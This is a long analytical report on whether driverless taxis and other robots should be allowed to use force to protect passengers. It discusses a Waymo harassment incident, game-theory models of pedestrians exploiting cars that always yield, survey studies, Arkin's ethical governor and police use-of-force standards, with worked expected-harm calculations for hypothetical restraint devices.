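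Even a machine with interests would have to meet the ordinary conditions of self-defence, and how much force was proportionate would depend on what it stood to lose. If a company kept a recent copy of the software on a server, the destruction of one car might be closer to an injury than to a death. Courts should also be careful about who makes the claim, because a company that is not allowed to seriously injure a thief to save a $100,000 vehicle would have a motive to say that the vehicle was defending itself.

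## What is the case for letting machines protect people by force?

The case for force is strongest when a car's passengers cannot get away. In January 2026, San Francisco resident Doug Fulop was in a Waymo with two other passengers when a man attacked the car, pounding on the windows and screaming that he wanted to murder them for "giving money to a robot". The attack lasted six minutes, according to The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car*, which relies on what Fulop told the Seattle Times.

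Fulop called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told him that he could not drive the car himself and that nobody could instruct it to move while a person was standing nearby. The attack ended after a crowd gathered, apparently siding with the attacker, and the man strayed far enough from the car for it to leave. Fulop believed the man would have broken through if he had kept hammering on one window instead of alternating between them. He may be wrong, because car windows are tough, but he had no way to check from the back seat.

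A driverless taxi stops when somebody comes close, to avoid hitting them. It stops for a man who has just threatened to kill the passengers just as it would for a child chasing a ball, so anyone willing to stand beside the car can keep it there. In 2024 a man blocked a Waymo with a woman inside because he wanted her phone number.

A human driver in Fulop's position would probably have driven away, and the law would probably have backed the driver. The threat was unlawful and already under way, and a man who beats on the glass while threatening to kill gives people good reason to fear for their lives. Pulling away at the risk of running over his foot would have been proportionate to that threat. Passengers in a driverless taxi lose this legal protection because of a company's rule about pedestrians. People who want machines to be allowed to use force can therefore argue that they are asking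 to restore a protection that passengers had with human drivers.

### A car that always gives way

Economists use the game of chicken to study contests of this kind. Two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, though both may die if neither swerves. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. According to *driving change*, an article from UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time, the pedestrian gives way to a car with a human driver but walks out in front of a self-driving car and wins. His blog post *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) explains that few pedestrians will gamble on a human driver being sober and attentive, but they can count on software to be both.

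Suppose, using invented numbers, that whoever waits loses five seconds and that a collision is as bad for each side as losing a million seconds. In each cell, the pedestrian's result comes first and the car's second.

| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −5 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

Let *p* be the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car will keep going. A pedestrian who steps out loses 1,000,000 × *p* seconds on average, and one who waits loses 5, so stepping out is better whenever *p* is below 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000. Most people would put a human driver's chance of not stopping well above that, so they wait. If a car is certain to yield, *p* is zero and the pedestrian loses nothing by stepping out. Each person who does so delays the car by five seconds, and a hundred of them delay it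 by more than eight minutes.

Fulop's attacker benefited from holding the car in place, not from crossing the road. If holding it was worth *G* seconds to him, he had a reason to stay as long as *G* was larger than *p* times the harm he expected. When *p* is zero, any *G* above zero is enough, so a bored teenager can hold a car that never threatens anybody as easily as a would-be killer can.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and three colleagues, 2018) examines how a car would have to behave to avoid this. In its model, Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same crossing along lines of squares. On every turn, each moves one square (slow) or two (fast) without knowing the other's choice. If the car is *y* squares away and the pedestrian *x*, the value of the position, *V*(*y*, *x*), is the value of a small game of chicken with four possible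 outcomes, worth *V*(*y*−1, *x*−1), *V*(*y*−1, *x*−2), *V*(*y*−2, *x*−1) and *V*(*y*−2, *x*−2). The solution works backwards from the crossing, where the payoffs are known.

When the car and the pedestrian are equally far from the point where their paths cross, each does best to slow down with a probability that starts low and rises towards one half as they get closer. As soon as one slows and the other does not, the faster one goes first. This nearly always happens in time, but neither is ever certain to have slowed, so there is always a small chance that they collide. If the car removed that chance by promising to yield, the pedestrian would have no reason to slow down.

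The result applies when each side can judge the other's intentions only from the other's position. Under those conditions, the model shows that promising never to hit people puts a car at a disadvantage if it has no other way to influence them. Fox and colleagues suggest that other kinds of signalling could reduce the collision risk. The model does not prove that a car must be willing to hit people, because a real car has a horn and lights, and could have a loudspeaker.

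### Do people really exploit it?

Several groups of researchers have seen people take advantage of driverless vehicles that always stop. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that ran a driverless minibus for several weeks on commuter routes in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it. Some pedestrians did it for fun while the passengers were trying to get to work.

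*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), by Moore, Currano and colleagues, describes studies using ordinary cars disguised as driverless ones, with fake sensors, a sign reading "Driverless Vehicle", and a driver hidden inside a costume that looked like a car seat. Over four years and five studies in three countries, the researchers observed ten cases of what they call griefing, a word from online games for deliberately harassing other players. The cases ranged from playful to aggressive. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many people walked past and did nothing. Griefing is also not a milder form of what happened to Fulop, since most people who would obstruct an empty-looking car for a laugh would presumably not threaten to kill anyone.

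*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) also predicts that pedestrians will cross more boldly if they assume that software is driving, and hesitate if they assume that a human is. It uses a separate model in which pedestrians are unsure what kind of vehicle is coming. But the prediction follows almost directly from the assumption that the software always stops, so it adds little to Millard-Ball's argument.

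Millard-Ball does not conclude that cars should threaten people. He thinks cities could protect traffic speeds with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or could welcome the change and give pedestrians more of the street. This is a reasonable view of traffic, since a city may decide that it is fair for taxi passengers to lose some time when people keep crossing in front of them. It is much harder to justify Fulop's six minutes to him on those grounds.

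### Replacing the collision with something milder

The models need a penalty for pedestrians who push in front of a car, though nobody in this literature wants cars to run people over. The penalty can be small if it comes often enough. In the table, a pedestrian waits if the chance of the penalty times its size, measured in seconds lost, is more than five seconds. A jet of cold water that bothers someone as much as losing 20 seconds would work if the car used it more than a quarter of the time, but a blast on the horn that bothers them as much as losing four seconds would not work even if the car used it every time. Camara and colleagues suggest both, describing the aim as "humiliating annoying pedestrians with horns or spraying them with water jets".

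Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, were the first to test the idea with a real autonomous vehicle. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small car that used Sequential Chicken to choose its speed. For safety, the car went no faster than 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking pace, and the pedestrians had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them too. A person in the car could stop it instantly by releasing a switch.

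Nobody was hit, and when the car and a pedestrian were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57 per cent of the time and the car 43 per cent. The experimenters moved the car's starting point after every crossing, closer if the pedestrian had gone first and further away if the car had, which would tend to even out these results. The more telling result is that the pedestrians' chance of having yielded rose from about zero at four metres from the crossing to nearly certain at the crossing itself, roughly as the model predicts. The curve fitted best if pedestrians regarded ending up in the same square as the car as no worse than losing three seconds, although people would normally treat being hit by a car as millions of times worse than losing a second.

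Soni and Fox suggest that the pedestrians were avoiding the discomfort of being so close to a machine. If so, a car could get through a crowd by being slightly unpleasant, without needing a credible threat of injury. But the pedestrians may instead have trusted the person with the switch. That person had to make three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian later admitted to deliberately testing whether the car would stop. Three people are too few to prove much, but they acted as Millard-Ball would expect of people who know that a car cannot hurt them.

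A penalty of this size would probably not have helped Fulop. A horn may deter someone who would lose five seconds by waiting, but a man in a murderous rage gains more by staying, and he may not be weighing consequences at all. A penalty severe enough to drive him away would be a weapon rather than a nuisance. Threatening people also carries a legal risk, which *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) examines. If a robot's behaviour makes a person reasonably feel threatened, that person may be justified in using force against it, even if the robot was doing nothing wrong. People may therefore be entitled to hit a car that edges towards them to make them move.

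### Robot self-defence

*A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) argues more directly for machines that fight off attackers. It defines robot self-defence as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from an attacker who poses an immediate physical threat, when there is no safe way to retreat. Despite the name, the definition excludes a robot that defends only itself, because people can repair or replace robots. The paper counts driverless cars as robots and focuses mainly on machines that normally do another job, such as a cleaning robot that might defend someone once or twice in its working life.

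The argument begins with the murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed to death in 1964 as she came home from work in the early morning. Later research found that newspapers had exaggerated how many neighbours watched and did nothing, but the argument does not depend on that. An attacker chooses the time, the place and a victim who looks weaker than he is. The victim loses seconds working out what is happening. Bystanders have to think of their own safety, and the police are usually somewhere else. A robot that is already there does not get scared or tired, and destroying it does not kill anyone.

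Cooney and colleagues add that a robot might be better for the attacker than a human defender. A frightened person may hit too hard or grab a knife, while a strong enough machine could hold the attacker off without injuring him. This is a good argument in principle, but it depends on the robot having the necessary skill, which they accept most current robots lack. They would allow force only when nothing milder can handle the threat, intervening is likely to do less harm than standing by, and the robot can be confident of both what it sees and what it can do. As one example, they suggest that a driverless car facing a violent carjacker might have the ability to override the feature that stops it from running people over.

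The researchers also surveyed the public. For *Robot Self-defense* (Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues, 2022), they showed people in Japan short animations that varied whether the defender was a humanoid robot or a driverless car and how much force the robot used. The 2023 paper extended this to the United States with the same eight videos, each eight seconds long. In every video, an attacker goes for a victim and a defender arrives to stop the attack. In one, a human defender pushes the attacker away. In others, a humanoid robot or a driverless car pushes the attacker away, or the humanoid responds to a lethal attack by shooting, pushing or disarming the attacker. In two more, the attacker is a robot.

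The team recruited 304 people in Japan through an agency and 307 in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable they found the defender's actions. The team discarded incomplete answers and those of people who gave the same score throughout, which left 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States. That removed fewer than one in fifty of the Japanese participants but about a fifth of the Americans, which suggests that many of the Americans were answering carelessly.

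Participants mostly accepted robots using force to protect people. They were most accepting of a robot that responded to a lethal attack with non-lethal force, by pushing or disarming the attacker. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans had no significant preference between a human and a humanoid robot. Americans were more willing to accept a robot that shot the attacker than the Japanese participants were. The overall difference between the countries was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

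The car was among the least acceptable defenders in both countries, along with the robot that shot someone. In Japan, it was the only defender with an average score below neutral. The car in the video only pushed the attacker, so the survey doesn't support the idea that people object to weapons but not to cars. Respondents may have had in mind that a car can seriously injure someone by pushing them.

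These ratings show that many people do not reject the idea of a protective robot, but they cannot show that such robots would make anyone safer. The question referred to "the person being attacked", so participants knew who the victim was, while a real machine would have to work that out. The robot's defence always came in time, and participants never saw a robot fail or hurt the wrong person. None of the videos showed a siren or an escape for comparison, so a high score could mean that people like force or only that they like seeing the victim rescued. Cooney and colleagues say that failed attempts and fights with no clear attacker still need study, and they acknowledge that some participants may have given answers they thought were socially acceptable.

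### Robots that carry the wounded

The most developed argument for arming a protective vehicle concerns robots that armies are developing to carry wounded soldiers off the battlefield. One example is the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot, which a human operator controls for now. The First Geneva Convention forbids attacks on medics and the wounded, but because some soldiers attack them anyway, medics may carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients. Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, argues that autonomous evacuation robots should be able to do the same.

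Defending the patient is the easier part of her argument. A soldier with a shattered leg cannot fight or run, and the Convention already requires medics to protect him. She then argues that the robot may also defend itself when it is carrying no one, though she accepts that it has no life to lose and no interest in surviving. The Convention protects medics between patients, and empty ambulances, because of the people they will help later, and a destroyed robot cannot fetch the next casualty.

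This is the best reason anyone has given for letting a machine protect itself, and it does not depend on the machine mattering for its own sake. It does not apply well to taxis. If a mob burns a robotaxi, the next customer waits a few minutes for another one, whereas a casualty whose rescue vehicle has been destroyed may bleed to death. The reason might apply to a driverless ambulance in a city, or to the last vehicle leaving a town ahead of a wildfire.

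Retter puts strict limits on the robot. It may use force only when it is highly certain that the attack is unlawful, so it has to let the enemy capture it or stop it to check that it is doing medical work. It should speak first and try non-lethal means before lethal ones. Like Arkin's robot at the checkpoint, it can wait before using force, in this case until someone fires on it. It can also put itself between the shooter and the patient. It has to treat both sides alike, so it might have to shoot at soldiers of the army that owns it. She thinks an army should settle who is responsible for mistakes before it sends such a robot out.

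Of the measures in her proposal, waiting would help most in a taxi. A car's body already shields the people inside, so a rule could forbid the car from doing anything that might hurt an attacker until he has broken, or nearly broken, the glass. This would prevent most misunderstandings with people who are merely drunk or angry, but it would also have left Fulop and his friends sitting in the car for the full six minutes.

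### Could the car just leave?

The main reply is that a car can give people most of the protection they need without attacking anybody. It can drive away, make a lot of noise or call for help, and if those work well enough, force is not necessary in the legal sense.

Driving away is the best-supported option, though the evidence is a single case. Fulop's ordeal ended when the car left, which it did as soon as the man was far enough away. Cooney and colleagues allow force only when safe retreat is impossible, and here it seems to have been impossible mainly because of Waymo's rule about people standing nearby. The man was moving between windows, so for some of those six minutes he was probably beside the car with the road ahead clear. If the car had been allowed to creep away from him then, at walking pace and sounding its horn, it might have got the passengers out much sooner. It could have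 run over his foot, but that risk is small compared with what he was threatening.

A car can't drive away without using force if one person stands in front of it and another stands behind. It would have to push someone with about two tonnes of metal, which is force however slowly the car moves. A rider who wants to frighten a pedestrian might also claim to be under attack to make the car advance. But most of the benefit may come from the easy cases, where the car has a clear path, and companies could change how their cars behave in those cases without deciding whether a machine may ever hurt anyone.

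The evidence for alarms is weaker. *Should robots be outfitted with self defense*, an article on a trade website, reports that a high-pitched screech from the K5, a security robot, helps to clear the area when people crowd around it. The people it mentions are children, who are presumably easier to scare off than a man trying to kill someone. Cooney and colleagues cite a study in which a robot's blinking red light warned people to stay away, but they only suggest that the same light might make attackers flee. Noise also attracts people, which helps only if they side with the victim. In Fulop's case the crowd seems to have favoured the attacker, though it did draw him away from the car.

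Fulop tried calling both the police and the company, but this did not end the attack. A call for help only works if it reaches someone who can send help and the help arrives in time. Cooney and colleagues mention a woman who pressed the emergency button on a security robot in 2019 to report a fight and found that the button was not connected to the police. The car's windows protected Fulop while he waited. Stronger windows would hurt nobody and would give the police a few more minutes to arrive, so it is odd that they get so little attention in arguments about whether cars should use force.

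Cooney and colleagues end their paper with an imagined attack in 2044, set in a country that does not let cars use force. The car in the story therefore behaves much as this report recommends. It gets between a woman and a man with a knife, sounds an alarm, floods the area with red light and messages the police. The man still catches her, and a humanoid robot that works as the building's caretaker has to push him off.

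These alternatives are weakest when the attacker is another passenger, because the car cannot drive away from him. Force is most needed in this case, but the car has no suitable means of using it.

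## What happens when the rule is written down for a machine?

Suppose a company equipped its taxis to use force on passengers, with devices such as belts that tighten and lock on command and a stun device in each seat. Its engineers would have to write a rule for when the software may use them. Under the obvious rule, the software would estimate the probability *p* that one passenger, A, is attacking another, B. It would list everything the car could do and discard the responses the company has forbidden. It would then pick the remaining response with the least expected harm, calculated by multiplying the harm in each possible case by its probability and adding the results.

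### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the designers decide what counts as a unit of harm. The car has four possible responses.

| Response | Harm to B if A is attacking | Harm to A |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 |
| Stop and unlock the doors | 20 | 1 |
| Restrain A | 8 | 10 |
| Incapacitate A | 2 | 25 |

If A is not attacking anyone, B suffers nothing, but A suffers the same harm as before, now as an innocent person. Harm to an innocent A counts in full. Harm to a guilty A might count for less, so let *w* be the weight it gets, from 1 (counts fully) to 0 (does not count). A response that leaves B with *b* units of harm and costs A *a* units then has an expected harm of

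*pb* + *a*(1 − *p* + *wp*).

With *w* = 1, this comes to 20*p* + 1 for stopping, 8*p* + 10 for restraint and 2*p* + 25 for incapacitation. Restraint is better than stopping when 8*p* + 10 is less than 20*p* + 1, which happens when *p* is above 0.75. Incapacitation would be better than restraint only if *p* were above 2.5, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the car never stuns anybody. Repeating the calculation for other weights gives these results:

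| Weight on harm to a guilty A | Restraint beats stopping when *p* is above | Incapacitation beats restraint when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | never |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Doing nothing is best only when *p* is below about 0.05, whatever the weight.

Suppose two companies' cars have the same cameras and both put *p* at 0.8, and the companies differ only in *w*, the moral weight they give to an attacker's harm. One company sets *w* at 0.5 and its car restrains A, while the other sets it at 0 and its car stuns him. A car can choose stunning over restraint only if *w* is below 0.4, because stunning spares B at most 6 more units of harm and does 15 more to A, and 6 divided by 15 is 0.4.

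The law does not specify *w*, but it seems to rule out both 0 and 1. With a weight of 0, the car could stun a guilty attacker to spare B a scratch, which would be disproportionate. The law of self-defence does not treat an attacker like a bystander, as a weight of 1 would. The right weight may also depend on why A is attacking. On Otsuka's view, a passenger who attacks during a psychotic episode should get a weight of 1, whereas Thomson's view allows a lower one. The software could not identify the kind of attacker from camera footage.

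A low weight on attackers also leads the car to stun people who are not attackers. With *w* = 0, a car that estimates *p* at 0.72 would stun A. Even if the software's probabilities are exactly right, 28 of every 100 people stunned at that level have done nothing. The formula counts the harm to them in full, but the benefit in the other 72 cases outweighs it.

The result also depends on other numbers, such as how much harm B suffers if the car stops. If that were 12 units instead of 20, restraint would never beat stopping when the attacker's injuries are given full weight, and even at zero weight *p* would have to be above 0.69. Designers could in principle estimate that harm better by studying assaults in taxis, but such studies wouldn't tell them how much an attacker's broken wrist ought to count.

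### What each legal test turns into

The legal condition of an unlawful threat becomes *p*, and to evaluate it the software has to determine not only whether A is hitting B but also who started the fight and whether that person has since stopped. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* cites *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man and stepped back, and the man then attacked him with a knife. The court held that stepping back revived Rowe's right to defend himself. Software that always treated whoever struck first as the aggressor would get this case wrong, and software that considered only the last few seconds would get it right by luck.

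A passenger who wants to stop fighting has no room to step back in a back seat. He might instead turn to the window, put his hands in his lap or ask the car to stop, and the designers would have to decide which of these counts as withdrawing. The duty to retreat raises a similar problem, because passengers can't leave a moving car. Since the car controls whether they can retreat, the rule should probably not count a failure to retreat against anyone until the car has stopped somewhere safe and unlocked the doors.

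If two passengers are hitting each other and the software cannot determine which one is defending himself, it might set *p* at 0.5 for each. At full or half weight, the rule in the example would stop the car and let them out. At zero weight, a rule that considered each passenger separately would restrain both, because 0.5 is above 0.43, even if it was certain that one of them was the victim.

If a rule allows force only against an imminent threat, the software has to predict what a passenger will do over some period, and the designers must set its length. If they choose two seconds, the car may do nothing about a man who is taking a knife out of his bag. If they choose ten minutes, the car may act on a threat that he would never have carried out.

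The legal test of necessity is whether something less harmful would have stopped the attack, which has a yes-or-no answer. That test doesn't fit the example, because every response leaves B with some harm and so none of them simply stops the attack. Designers could instead set a limit on the harm to B and tell the car to use the mildest response that stays within it. If the limit is 20 units, the car stops. If it is 10, the car restrains A, and if it is 5, the car stuns him. The company would then be choosing the limit instead of the weight, with much the same effect.

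Proportionality requires a common unit for different kinds of harm. Suppose a locking belt breaks A's wrist and spares B a terrifying minute. Researchers could ask people how many such minutes they would endure to avoid a broken wrist, or look at what juries award for each. Either method produces an average, but the wrist may belong to a violinist, and B may have been assaulted before. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, raise a similar problem about the decision to go to war, where the costs include both lives and moral wrongs, which are hard to put on one scale. They also point out that people confuse proportionality with precision. A stun device that delivers exactly the same shock every time is precise, but whether the shock is proportionate depends on what the person was doing.

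Even stunning would pass a proportionality test in the example, because stunning a guilty A causes 25 units of harm and prevents 38. The argument against stunning has to rest on necessity, because restraint provides most of the same benefit with much less harm to A.

### Putting the rules in strict order

A designer who dislikes weights might rank the goals instead, so that the car considers a lower goal only when its options serve the higher goals equally well. Asimov wrote his Laws this way, and Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, remark that even such simple rules can create unexpected dilemmas. Ranked rules also produce extreme behaviour when information is uncertain.

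Suppose the car's first goal is to protect B. At *p* = 0.01, B's expected harm is 0.4 units if the car does nothing and 0.02 if it stuns A, so the car stuns A even though he is 99 per cent likely to be innocent. Now suppose the first goal is never to risk harming an innocent person. At *p* = 0.99, there is still a 1 per cent chance that A is innocent, and stopping the car would do him one unit of harm, so the car drives on while A strangles B. In each case, a tiny difference on the first goal outweighs any difference on the second.

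The usual fix is a threshold, such as treating A as an attacker only when *p* is above 0.9. Thresholds are easier to explain to the public than weights, but they also imply weights. In the example, a company that stuns people only when *p* is above 0.9 is acting as if harm to an attacker has a weight of slightly under 0.3. To be consistent, it would also have to restrain people whenever *p* is above 0.49, which it might not want to do. Calculating the implied weight is a useful way to check a company's claim that it has avoided moral arithmetic.

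A flat ban on incapacitation works better than a full ranking. If the company deletes that response from the list before the calculation begins, the result stays the same for anyone who gives an attacker's harm a weight of 0.4 or more. At zero weight, the ban leaves B at most 6 units worse off, and the loss is that large only when the software is certain that A is guilty. The loss shrinks as *p* falls and is zero below 0.71. That seems a small loss for removing the response that does the most damage when the software is wrong, though it could be larger with other numbers.

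### A robot with two others to rescue

Most work on machines with moral rules has been theoretical or done in simulation. In 2017, Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only two projects that had put even limited moral principles into real robots. One was Winfield's own, which tested a ranked rule in a laboratory in Bristol.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole in the floor. One robot had a simulator that predicted the results of its own next actions and of the other robots' movements. Every half second, it could test about 30 possible actions, looking up to ten seconds ahead. A second robot, which stood in for a human, could avoid collisions but could not detect the hole.

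The researchers explained the rule with danger scores from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their illustration, the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, bumping into the human before she reaches the hole. Under this rule, the robot uses force on the person it is rescuing because a low-speed collision has a danger score of 4 and a fall has a score of 10. Even with a strict ranking, someone had to choose those scores.

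With one robot to rescue, the method worked in every run. The rescuer left its path and got in the way, and the other robot turned aside to avoid a collision. The researchers then added a second robot to rescue, with both heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time (19 runs) and both about 9 per cent (3 runs). Gizmodo, quoting New Scientist, reports that it saved neither in the other 14.

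Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, calls the behaviour in one of the failed runs "dithering". The rescuer tried to save both robots at once and reached neither in time. Its software made a new decision every half second with no record of the previous one, and it had no basis for choosing between the robots when both were in equal danger. The rescuer succeeded as often as it did by chance, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so one sometimes appeared to be in danger first.

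The researchers could easily have added a rule for breaking ties, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones. That is a fair point if the choice is between a child and an adult. When the options don't differ in any relevant way, though, tossing a coin and sticking with the result would probably have saved at least one robot in most runs, and few ethicists would object.

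The experiment also made the robot's task easier than a taxi's would be. A tracking system around the arena gave the rescuer the position of everything, the hole was certainly dangerous, and no robot was attacking another. The rescuer still failed completely in two-fifths of the hard runs. A taxi with two fighting passengers would face the same kind of tie with much worse information. If *p* for one of them kept moving above and below 0.55, a car that counted an attacker's harm at half would repeatedly tighten and release his belt.

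Engineers normally fix this with two thresholds, so that the car restrains a passenger above 0.55 and releases him only below, say, 0.4. But a passenger who is already restrained then stays restrained at *p* = 0.45, which would not have been high enough to restrain him in the first place. It would be better for the car to keep to its mild decisions, such as staying stopped once it has stopped, and to abandon severe ones as soon as the evidence for them weakens.

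### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write rules of force as software comes from Arkin, who argued that military robots do not need self-preservation. He and two colleagues at Georgia Tech built a program called an ethical governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, and tested it on a simulated military drone. When the drone's main software proposes an attack, the governor either passes the command to the weapon or blocks it.

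The governor first turns sensor data into simple statements, such as that the target is inside an authorised zone or close to a hospital. It then checks these against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the orders for that mission. The governor blocks any attack that would break a prohibition. If an attack would break none, the governor still blocks it unless the orders require it.

Any remaining attack goes through a proportionality step. The governor selects the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different positions for releasing it. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest expected carnage. It then looks up how much collateral damage is allowed for a target of that importance. On a five-level scale, level 1 allows none, level 2 a little, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a great deal. If the best position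 would still exceed the limit, the governor switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, the drone does not fire.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries count as cultural property. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which a large bomb would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi. The designers made up the weapon data and the table of acceptable damage for the demonstration, so these results show only that the program follows its rules.

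The proportionality step starts with the most effective weapon and moves down only if that one would do too much damage. A car built this way would consider the stun device first and, if 25 units of harm to A fell below its limit, would never consider restraint. A self-defence rule should start with the mildest response and move up. The governor's search also considers only positions from which the weapon would destroy the target. That suits an attack meant to harm the target, but a defender is trying to stop the attacker, and harming him is at best a means of doing so.

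The governor also relies on other software for the most difficult input, which is whether the target is an enemy soldier and how certain that is. People set the required certainty before the mission. New Scientist's *Ethical trap* reports Arkin's view that military robots are a comparatively easy place to start, because people have thought about the laws of war for thousands of years and written them into treaties. No treaty defines which shoves by a taxi passenger count as attacks. A soldier's status also usually makes him a lawful target, but a passenger's never does, so the software has to judge the passenger's conduct from moment to moment.

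Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that he believed the same framework could apply to service robots and that his group had already developed a version for health care. Its use of two separate programs would suit a taxi well. One program proposes force, and the other can only block the proposal and report which rule it would have broken. An investigator could read that report afterwards. A weighted sum leaves only the scores of the options, without such an explanation.

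In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield prefers consequences to duties because a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts on duties. The governor shows that duties are easy to encode when they refer to things on a map, such as hospitals. A duty not to hit anyone who is only defending himself is hard to encode because whether he is defending himself depends on who did what first.

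Arkin still used the convoy and the taxi in later work for the Pentagon's research agency. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues aim to give each weapon system a readiness score. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. They plan to run each system through many simulated variants of a mission and account for the mission's difficulty. They also plan to credit abilities beyond what the law requires, such as finding an alternative to shooting a child soldier when shooting would be lawful.

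A taxi company could use this kind of testing to simulate a thousand versions of a fight, varying who moved first and what each person was holding, and see where the car's response changes. That would reveal inconsistent rules before anyone got hurt, but it could not show whether the rules give the right weight to harm suffered by an attacker.

Better machines may need severe force less often. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood accepts the usual claims for armed robots: they aim better than people, process information faster and can take the risk of moving closer to check a target. He argues that such a robot could usually stop an enemy without killing him, so killing would be unnecessary and therefore wrong. In the worked example, if a more skilful restraint left B with 4 units of harm instead of 8, then even at zero weight stunning would win only when *p* was above 0.88 instead of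 0.71. But Wood's argument depends on the machine having those abilities. A car cannot move closer to check a passenger in its back seat, and a designer who could not build a good restraint might fall back on the stun device.

### A robot with a police officer's job

Police officers already have legal authority to use force, so their rules might seem a better model for a civilian machine than the laws of war. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, examines whether a robot could follow them. An earlier draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, begins with the problem of which rules to build in. Standards for American police vary by place, and many fall short of international ones. Under the United Nations principles, an officer may use force only if it is necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury. The force must be discriminate and proportionate, and the officer must be accountable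 to the public for it. Asaro thinks a designer may build in a local standard that is stricter than these principles, but not a laxer one.

For a taxi fleet, that would mean using the strictest rule from any place it serves, or at least never dropping below the international minimum. The designers could put the minimum into the third step of the procedure, so the car discards restraint and incapacitation unless B faces death or grave injury. The weight *w* would still matter when B faces such harm, but would no longer decide what happens to a passenger who slaps somebody.

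Recognising a threat is harder than choosing a standard. Police officers and members of the public often disagree about which gestures are threatening, and people can avoid making a threatening gesture only if they know how the other side will interpret it. Asaro describes the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King in 1991. Expert witnesses went through the video frame by frame, as much video analysis software does. They presented a movement of King's ankle, made while officers were beating him on the ground, as a sign that he meant to get up and fight.

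The King case points to a flaw that would affect any machine that restrains people. Force makes its target move, and the software may treat that movement as evidence that he is an attacker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software puts *p* at 0.5 and restrains A, who then thrashes about. Its designers trained it on people who were free to move, and in that group 90 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of innocent people thrashed. The odds therefore rise from even to 9 to 1, and *p* becomes 0.9. But perhaps 60 per cent of innocent people would thrash if a belt had just pinned them to a seat. If the figure for attackers is still 90 per cent, the correct odds are 90 to 60, and *p* is only 0.6.

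At full weight, a car that correctly estimates *p* at 0.6 would release A, while a car that estimates it at 0.9 would keep holding him. At zero weight, the car that estimates 0.9 would stun him. The software should therefore discount a person's reactions to the machine's force. Designers cannot measure how much to discount them without observing innocent people under restraint.

A duty to warn also causes trouble, because a designer would naturally turn it into a message and a timer, after which the car may treat a passenger who has not obeyed as a threat. Asaro mentions a deaf man whom police shot after he failed to follow spoken orders. A passenger might also not speak the language, or might be having a seizure or a panic attack. A car could speak the message, show it on a screen and flash the cabin lights, but a failure to respond should still not raise *p* by much.

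Asaro concludes that nobody should authorise machines to use violent force on people. His examples support the slightly narrower conclusion that present police standards rely on human judgements nobody knows how to write down. Human officers made the mistakes he describes, so the examples show that training a machine on officers' past conduct would be a poor idea, but not that a machine would do worse.

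### When a passenger is right to resist the car

The procedure has so far assumed that a passenger starts the violence. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* considers violence that starts because a person fears a machine. It classifies each case by who poses the threat, who does the protecting and whom they protect. One person fighting off another is (human, human, self). The paper studies (robot, human, self) in detail, where a person fights off a robot.

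In one of the article's scenarios, a tired person is walking home alone at night, and a robot follows at what its designers consider a polite distance. When the pavement widens, the robot speeds up to pass, and the person hits it. The person had good reason to be afraid and so may well have acted lawfully, even though the robot did nothing wrong. The article argues that courts should be more forgiving here than in fights between people, because there are no widely understood manners for robots. A robot is also only property, so destroying it can be a proportionate response to a fairly small threat.

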